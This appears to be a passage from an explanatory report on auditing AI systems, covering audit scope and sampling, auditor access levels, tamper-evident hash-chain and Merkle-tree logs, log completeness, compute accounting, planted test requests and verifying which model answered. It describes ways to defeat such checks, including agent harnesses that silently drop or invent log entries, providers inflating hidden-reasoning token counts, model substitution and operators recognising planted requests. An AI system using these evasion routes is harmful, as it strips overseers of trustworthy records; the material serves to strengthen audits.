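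An *unqualified* opinion is one in which the auditor has no reservations. Suppose an AI company handles 1 billion requests a year and hires an auditor to test one control, which is that staff review every conversation flagged by the misuse classifier within 24 hours. The audit covers the consumer app, one model version, and July to September. The consumer app receives 60% of all requests, and that version answers 70% of them. If use is even through the year, the number of requests in scope is:

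1,000,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 92/365 ≈ 106 million

The classifier flagged 20,000 conversations in that period. The auditor draws 60 of them at random and finds that staff reviewed them all on time. The auditor can honestly write that the control worked effectively, in all material respects, during the period. But about 89% of the year's requests were outside the audit's scope, including every request from business customers and every internal use.

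Even within the scope, the sample leaves some doubt. If a share *f* of reviews was late, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no late review is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 2%, staff were late reviewing 400 of the 20,000 conversations, but a sample of 60 would contain no late reviews about 30% of the time. Increasing the sample to 150 would reduce that chance to about 5%. If a sample of 60 contains no late reviews, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of all reviews, or roughly 1,000, were late.

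The opinion also depends on what the auditor tested. The classifier selected the 20,000 conversations, so the auditor could not sample any misuse the classifier missed. If it had missed half of all the fraud on the app, the wording of the opinion would be the same.

Whoever sets an audit's scope can change the result without lying. Suppose reviews ran late only from October to December, after the company released a new model. If the company chooses which quarter to audit, it can avoid that one. An auditor who picks a quarter at random has a one-in-four chance of examining it, and an auditor who covers the whole year will include it. Covering the whole year would also raise the share of requests in scope from 11% to 42%, and including every model version would raise it to 60%. To raise it further, the auditor would have to examine business accounts and internal use, where the records are harder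 to get.

An audit report could easily show these limits by giving the share of all requests that were in scope, the sample size, and the name of whoever chose the period and the channels. A company could object that its total number of requests is commercially sensitive, but a percentage does not reveal the total.

### How much access auditors need

Auditors and companies also disagree about how closely an auditor should be able to examine a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further. The paper uses *outside-the-box* access to mean access to information about how the developer built, tested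 and deployed the system, including documents, data and internal results.

The argument for letting auditors see inside a model is partly about efficiency. An auditor who can see how each part of a prompt changes the model's calculations can search systematically for prompts that cause failures, while a black-box tester has to guess. An auditor who can train the model further can also reveal abilities that it normally refuses to use. An auditor who sees only answers can't always tell which part of a system produced them, as in the tests of Claude Fable 5.1, where an older model answered many of the requests.

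In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. The Commission's rules on evaluations now list most of the kinds of access that Casper and colleagues had asked for, but the Commission has not announced an evaluation that uses those rules.

When the Commission was drafting those rules, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that API access should be the normal method and anything deeper a last resort, because weights and source code are among a company's most valuable secrets. It also argued that an expert who evaluates several competitors could leak secrets between them, even unintentionally. It objected to switching off logs because companies need them to detect intruders and meet other legal duties.

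The objection about theft is the most serious, but it mainly concerns where auditors work. An auditor who examines the weights on the company's own machines, in a room without an internet connection, cannot easily carry them away. The objection to experts who work for several companies is weaker, because few people are qualified to do this work and those who have seen several companies' safeguards are better able to recognise poor ones. The concern about logs is also reasonable, and CCIA Europe suggested a controlled environment that preserves them. The Commission could also keep its own log during an evaluation, to preserve evidence of what its experts did without showing the company the test prompts.

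The Commission accepted some of the industry's requests. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and the final text gives them 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. Companies can raise concerns about an expert's independence, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. In proceedings over a fine, unredacted files normally go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The Commission kept its power to switch off logging and to take urgent measures before opening proceedings. CCIA Europe also wanted experts to have to delete what they had received once their contract ended. The Commission did not add this duty, which would have protected companies without weakening any evaluation.

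Deeper access to a model does not let an auditor see more of its use. An auditor with the weights of Mythos could measure how well it writes exploits, but could not find out whether any customer had asked for one. That would require logs from each channel, which the developer may not have. Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box access comes closest to covering use, because it includes information about deployment. Employee-level access helps auditors little if no employee can read the text, as with ZDR and customer-held logs. To examine that use, an auditor would need permission from the customers, contract by contract.

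## Checking a record that the operator controls

Suppose a bank lets an auditor read its AI logs. The bank's staff and software send about 1 million requests a month to a rented model under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, and the bank saves every prompt and response in its own cloud account. It also runs an open-weight model on ten chips in its own data centre. The auditor wants to know whether anyone on the trading desk used AI to disguise losses in March.

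Real banks are moving towards this arrangement. Help Net Security reports that with Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own access policies and audit logging apply to the stored data. The bank therefore controls both the log and the record of who has opened or deleted parts of it. Under zero data retention, the developer normally has no copy of the text to check the log against. An industry group quoted by Anthropic says that eight of its members helped settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. Its list does not mention how an outsider could tell whether the log is accurate.

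The auditor needs the log to have *tamper evidence*, which means that an outsider can detect any later change to it, and *completeness*, which means that it contains everything it should. Cryptography works well for tamper evidence, but a log can pass every cryptographic test even if the software never recorded half of the month's requests.

### Detecting a change

A *hash chain* uses hashes, the short fingerprints from the attestation reports described earlier, to tie each log entry to everything before it:

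hash<sub>n</sub> = fingerprint(entry<sub>n</sub>, hash<sub>n−1</sub>)

If someone edits a trader's prompt at entry 300,000, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If the editor updates the stored hash to match, entry 300,001 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working log of this kind for events such as deployment approvals. The log's verification program recomputes the chain from a fixed starting value and reports where the first mismatch is.

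An administrator at the bank can alter an entry and quickly recompute every later hash, so the chain protects against the bank only if someone outside holds a recent hash. If the bank sends the latest hash to its auditor every midnight, a log rewritten after that will no longer match the auditor's hash. The bank could still rewrite a day's entries before midnight. Sending the hash every hour would reduce that window to an hour.

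*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with an attacker who takes over the machine that stores the log. Its design combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes over time. An intruder cannot read entries written before the break-in, or alter or destroy them without detection. This helps an honest operator against an intruder, but it does not make entries written after the break-in trustworthy.

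Hash chains are awkward when an auditor wants to check one entry. To connect entry 300,000 to the hash at the end of the month, the auditor needs data on the 700,000 entries after it. A *Merkle tree* makes this much shorter. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries:

root = hash( hash(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), hash(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>) )

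To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the bank hands over the entry, h<sub>4</sub>, and the combined hash of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root that the bank lodged earlier. A log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, these hashes total 640 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other prompts.

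*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the tree to a growing log whose keeper is not trusted. Auditors can ask the keeper to prove that an entry is still there and that today's log contains the earlier one unchanged. According to *Right to History* (2026), the proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 KB. Crosby and Wallach measured a logging rate of more than 1,750 events a second, while the bank logs about one request every 2.6 seconds.

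This kind of tree already works on a large scale. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, relies on it (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014). Its public logs also guard against a trick that a private log allows. The bank could keep two versions of its log and give the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to its regulator. Each version would pass every test, and the two recipients would discover the trick only by comparing roots.

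Researchers have begun applying these methods to AI. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) chains the actions of an AI agent, groups them into Merkle trees, and posts the results on a blockchain, a public database with copies on many computers. It encrypts the content by default, so the operator can disclose single events. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies durable receipts for individual policy decisions by an AI system. It provides no public witness, so a bank using it would have to find outsiders to compare copies.

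Ordinary software is far behind these proposals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen programs for running AI agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the program wrote about itself.

### What a sealed log leaves out

If the trader's request never reached the logging software, the chain has no broken link. Entry 300,000 follows entry 299,999, and every hash matches.

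Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no test that reads only the log can establish that the log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the trading desk sent three requests and the log contains all three. In the second, it sent a fourth that bypassed the log. The log is identical in both, so the test must give the same answer in both, and "complete" would be wrong in the second. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

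Dai and colleagues showed this with real software. The program that runs an AI agent, called a *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made that harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found an unintentional omission. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. If the bank used such a harness, its logs would look orderly but omit some of the agent's attempts to make several tool calls at once.

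An auditor also has to establish what "complete" covers. If the bank says "We log all our AI use", the claim is too vague to test. Zhao wants a claim to name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The bank could instead claim that its log contains every request sent from its accounts to the rented model between 1 and 31 March. One missing request would disprove that claim, but proving it requires a record that the bank did not write.

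### Comparing the log with bills and computing time

The cloud host's bill is the easiest outside record to get. If the March log adds up to 2.00 billion tokens and the bill to 2.05 billion, the missing 50 million could be 25,000 requests of average length or 50 agent tasks of a million tokens each. The bill does not show which, or whether the trading desk was involved.

The bill may also be wrong. Many models produce hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but do not receive, so the bank cannot log it. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check the hidden tokens against cryptographic commitments, which stop a provider from changing its data later. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ways around three frameworks for auditing token counts. In the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection,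 so a $100 charge for that reasoning would become about $1,569. Even when users could see all the reasoning, a provider could over-report it by about 51%.

If an auditor checks a bank's log against the provider's bill, an inflated bill would make an honest bank look as if it had hidden requests, and a dishonest bank could blame a real gap on the bill. Comparing the number of requests avoids most of this problem, but the totals can match even when the records differ. For example, a bank could delete 10,000 awkward requests from its log and add 10,000 invented harmless ones without changing the total.

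The auditor should therefore match individual requests in both directions, as Zhao recommends. Checking that every request on the provider's list appears in the bank's log tests whether the log is complete, and checking the reverse tests whether the logged requests actually happened. A list of request numbers, times and accounts contains no prompts, so a provider could supply it even under ZDR.

Dai and colleagues tried this two-way comparison on AI agents. A program outside the harness recorded every message between the harness and the model. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People and AI models that read the records without that program's log did much worse. The best AI model detected only about half of the alterations in an earlier set.

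A record of the text alone can still contain false information. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message log, so the log contained the false result. A separate record of which processes had run, and whether they had succeeded, exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. For the bank's agents, the equivalent would be a payment system's own record of which payments went through.

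The bank could run a separate recorder like this on its network. That would catch faulty software or a rogue trader, but it would be less reliable if the managers were under suspicion, because the network team works for them too. The model's provider is more independent. In the *Hearsay* study, the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the outside record byte for byte, but under ZDR the provider has no copies. If the contract allowed it, the provider could keep a hash of each exchange combined with a random number, which the bank would store beside the entry. The random number would prevent anyone from recovering a short prompt from the hash alone by guessing.

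The bank receives no token bill for the open-weight model it runs in its own data centre, so the auditor can instead check whether the logged work accounts for the chips' time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this *compute accounting*, in which the declared work has to add up to the data centre's total capacity.

Ten chips provide 7,200 chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator's log accounts for 5,000 of them and power meters show that the chips were idle for another 1,900. The remaining 300 chip-hours could be tests and restarts, or they could be unlogged use. If an average request takes 18 chip-seconds, 300 chip-hours is enough for 60,000 requests.

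*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this kind of check works by showing that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. The approach suits the training of a large model, which takes enormous amounts of computing, but it works badly for the trading desk because 14 incriminating requests would take about four minutes on one chip.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a chip drew while idle, answering requests or training. A program that had learned only what idle time and answering look like flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Physical measurements have a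 similar limit, however, because incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine the method.

This could show that someone at the bank was secretly retraining the model, perhaps to weaken its refusals. But it would not show an unlogged question from a trader, since the chip is supposed to be answering questions.

### Receipts and planted requests

Users can also keep their own evidence. *VCT* (2026) describes a system that turns each question and answer into a hash linked to the one before, so changing either one later breaks the link. Unlike ordinary logs, it also handles conversations that branch or that users delete.

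If the provider signed a receipt for each exchange and returned it with the answer, a bank employee could prove that the log has a gap by producing a receipt for an exchange that is not in it. This check depends on people choosing to produce their receipts, so it would work when an employee has a grievance but not when a trader has used AI to disguise losses.

Numbering the receipts would remove much of that weakness. If the provider numbered the bank's requests in order, and the bank had to store each receipt with its entry, a missing number would reveal an omission without anyone coming forward. The auditor would also need the provider's latest number, or the bank could drop the last 1,000 requests of the month unnoticed. The provider would have to number requests correctly, but it would not need to keep any text.

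The auditor can also test the log without relying on the provider, by sending requests through the bank's systems and later looking for them in the log. If a fraction *f* of entries is missing at random, the chance that at least one of *n* planted requests is missing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the bank's entries are missing, or 10,000 a month. Ten planted requests have about a 10% chance of revealing the gap, 100 have a 63% chance, and 299 have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If all 299 planted requests are in the log, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of entries are missing, but nearly 10,000 a month could still be missing.

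The formula assumes that each planted request is as likely to go missing as any real one, and there are several ways for that to fail:

- **The route differs.** If the auditor uses the staff chat app and the trading desk's software uses the Amazon Bedrock endpoint that the customer's log misses, all 299 planted requests will appear and all the desk's requests will be missing.
- **The task differs.** An auditor who sends simple questions would never trigger the fault in SWE-agent, which dropped only certain kinds of reply.
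- **Someone recognises the auditor.** If the people who run the log can spot 90% of the planted requests and make sure to keep them, only about 30 still test anything. The chance of finding a 1% gap falls from 95% to 26%.
- **Someone removes particular entries.** A manager who deletes 14 prompts about a trading loss won't touch the auditor's requests, so planting more of them doesn't help.

A lodged hash would reveal the manager's deletion if the deletion happened after the bank sent the hash. To detect the other failures, the auditor has to make the planted requests resemble real ones. They must come from ordinary staff accounts and through every route into the model, with tasks like those each department gives it, at times the log's administrators cannot predict. The auditor should also lodge a hash of the list of planted requests with a third party beforehand, so that neither side can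 later dispute what was on it.

A few planted requests on each route are usually enough to find large faults. If half of one desk's requests never reach the log, five planted requests from that desk have a 97% chance of revealing the gap. A 95% chance of detecting a 1% gap requires 299 requests per desk, for a total of 5,980 across 20 desks.

### Which model gave the answer

The log may also name the wrong model. An entry from March might record that a particular model told the trader a hedge was sound, when the provider had run a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights.

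Running the prompt again and comparing the answers doesn't settle whether the record is accurate, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. The paper's method allows for such differences. A model normally chooses each token partly with random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. If the verifier uses the same weights and seed, more than 98% of the tokens match, and the rest differ only slightly.

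A provider can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely (*quantisation*). The method distinguished a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. Subtler cost-saving changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the verifier and the provider used different chips, the standard version of the test missed the smallest changes on one of the three models.

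The method suits the bank's own open-weight model, since the auditor can download the same file. The bank must also record the seed and share any changes it has made to the weights. The method would probably also reveal that someone had rewritten an answer before the software hashed it, because the model would be unlikely to choose those words. But the bank could still replace the trader's conversation in the log with an innocent prompt and the model's real answer to it, and the replay would match.

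Outsiders can't use Karvonen and colleagues' method to check a closed model such as Claude, because they don't have the weights. *One Token Is Enough* compares the first tokens a service returns when someone asks it the same everyday question many times. This needs only ordinary access, but it identifies only the model answering on the day of the test, so it can't establish which model answered earlier requests.

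A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a provider prove that it had run a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a fixed fingerprint of the model, then attaches to each answer a proof that anyone can check within seconds. Making the proof is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving one such pass for each of the bank's million monthly requests would keep about 310 chips running continuously, and the strongest models are much larger.

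The computing needed to prove a model's output may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to have proved a 31-billion-parameter model's output at 53 tokens a second on one chip, but the figure comes from a blog post that no independent reviewer has checked.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of each computation. If a share *s* of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* samples catch it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, the same formula as for planted requests. The provider does not have to disclose the weights, hidden instructions or hidden reasoning, or change its normal software.

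The trade-off is that, under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 450 seconds. Song's preprint is the work of one independent researcher, and parts of the design remain unfinished.

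### Which test the model passed

The bank may also want evidence that its model passed a safety test. Normally it has to trust a published score, because the developer does not share the weights and the tester does not share the questions.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside the protected hardware described earlier. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test, and this statement goes into a public log. Later, the bank can check that a model's hash matches that of the tested model when it sends a prompt to a model in the same kind of hardware. A scheme like this might suit the ARC Prize Foundation, which has to keep its puzzles secret.

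The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on ordinary processors because the hardware did not support graphics chips. Memory limits required a 4-bit version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on a graphics chip.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware, ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 |
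| Same number of processor cores, no protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no protection | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the protected test on ordinary processors cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The protection multiplied the cost by 2.2, and most of the rest of the increase came from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics chips that support the same protection. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, which in this case was Amazon.

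An attested score shows which test was run on which model, but not whether the test was good or what the bank's traders asked the model afterwards.

### What the auditor still has to trust

Each check leaves the auditor relying on someone:

| Check | What it can reveal | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lodged with an outsider | Changes and deletions after that date | That the entries were true when the software wrote them |
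| Provider's list of requests | Missing or invented requests to the rented model | The provider's list |
| Compute accounting | Large amounts of unlogged use on the bank's chips | The list of chips and the estimate of their speed |
| Signed receipts | Missing or altered exchanges | The signer, and for unnumbered receipts, the people who hold them |
| Planted requests | Random gaps and unlogged routes | That nobody in the bank can recognise them |
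| Replay with the same seed | A substituted model or a rewritten answer | That the logged prompt is the one the trader sent |
| Attested test | Which model got which score | The hardware's maker, and whoever wrote the test |

For the trading desk, the strongest practical combination is a hash lodged every hour and the provider's list of requests. If every request on the list appears in the log and the hashes match, the auditor can be fairly confident that the bank did not drop a request or edit one later. But the provider's list has no text, so the bank could have replaced the trader's prompt with a harmless one before the next hash was lodged. To rule that out, the auditor would need a hash of the text from the provider, or a receipt.

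These checks also cover only the accounts and machines that the auditor knows about. If a trader asked a chatbot the question on a personal phone, the request would appear in neither the bank's log nor the provider's list of the bank's requests, and the bank would still pass every test in the table.
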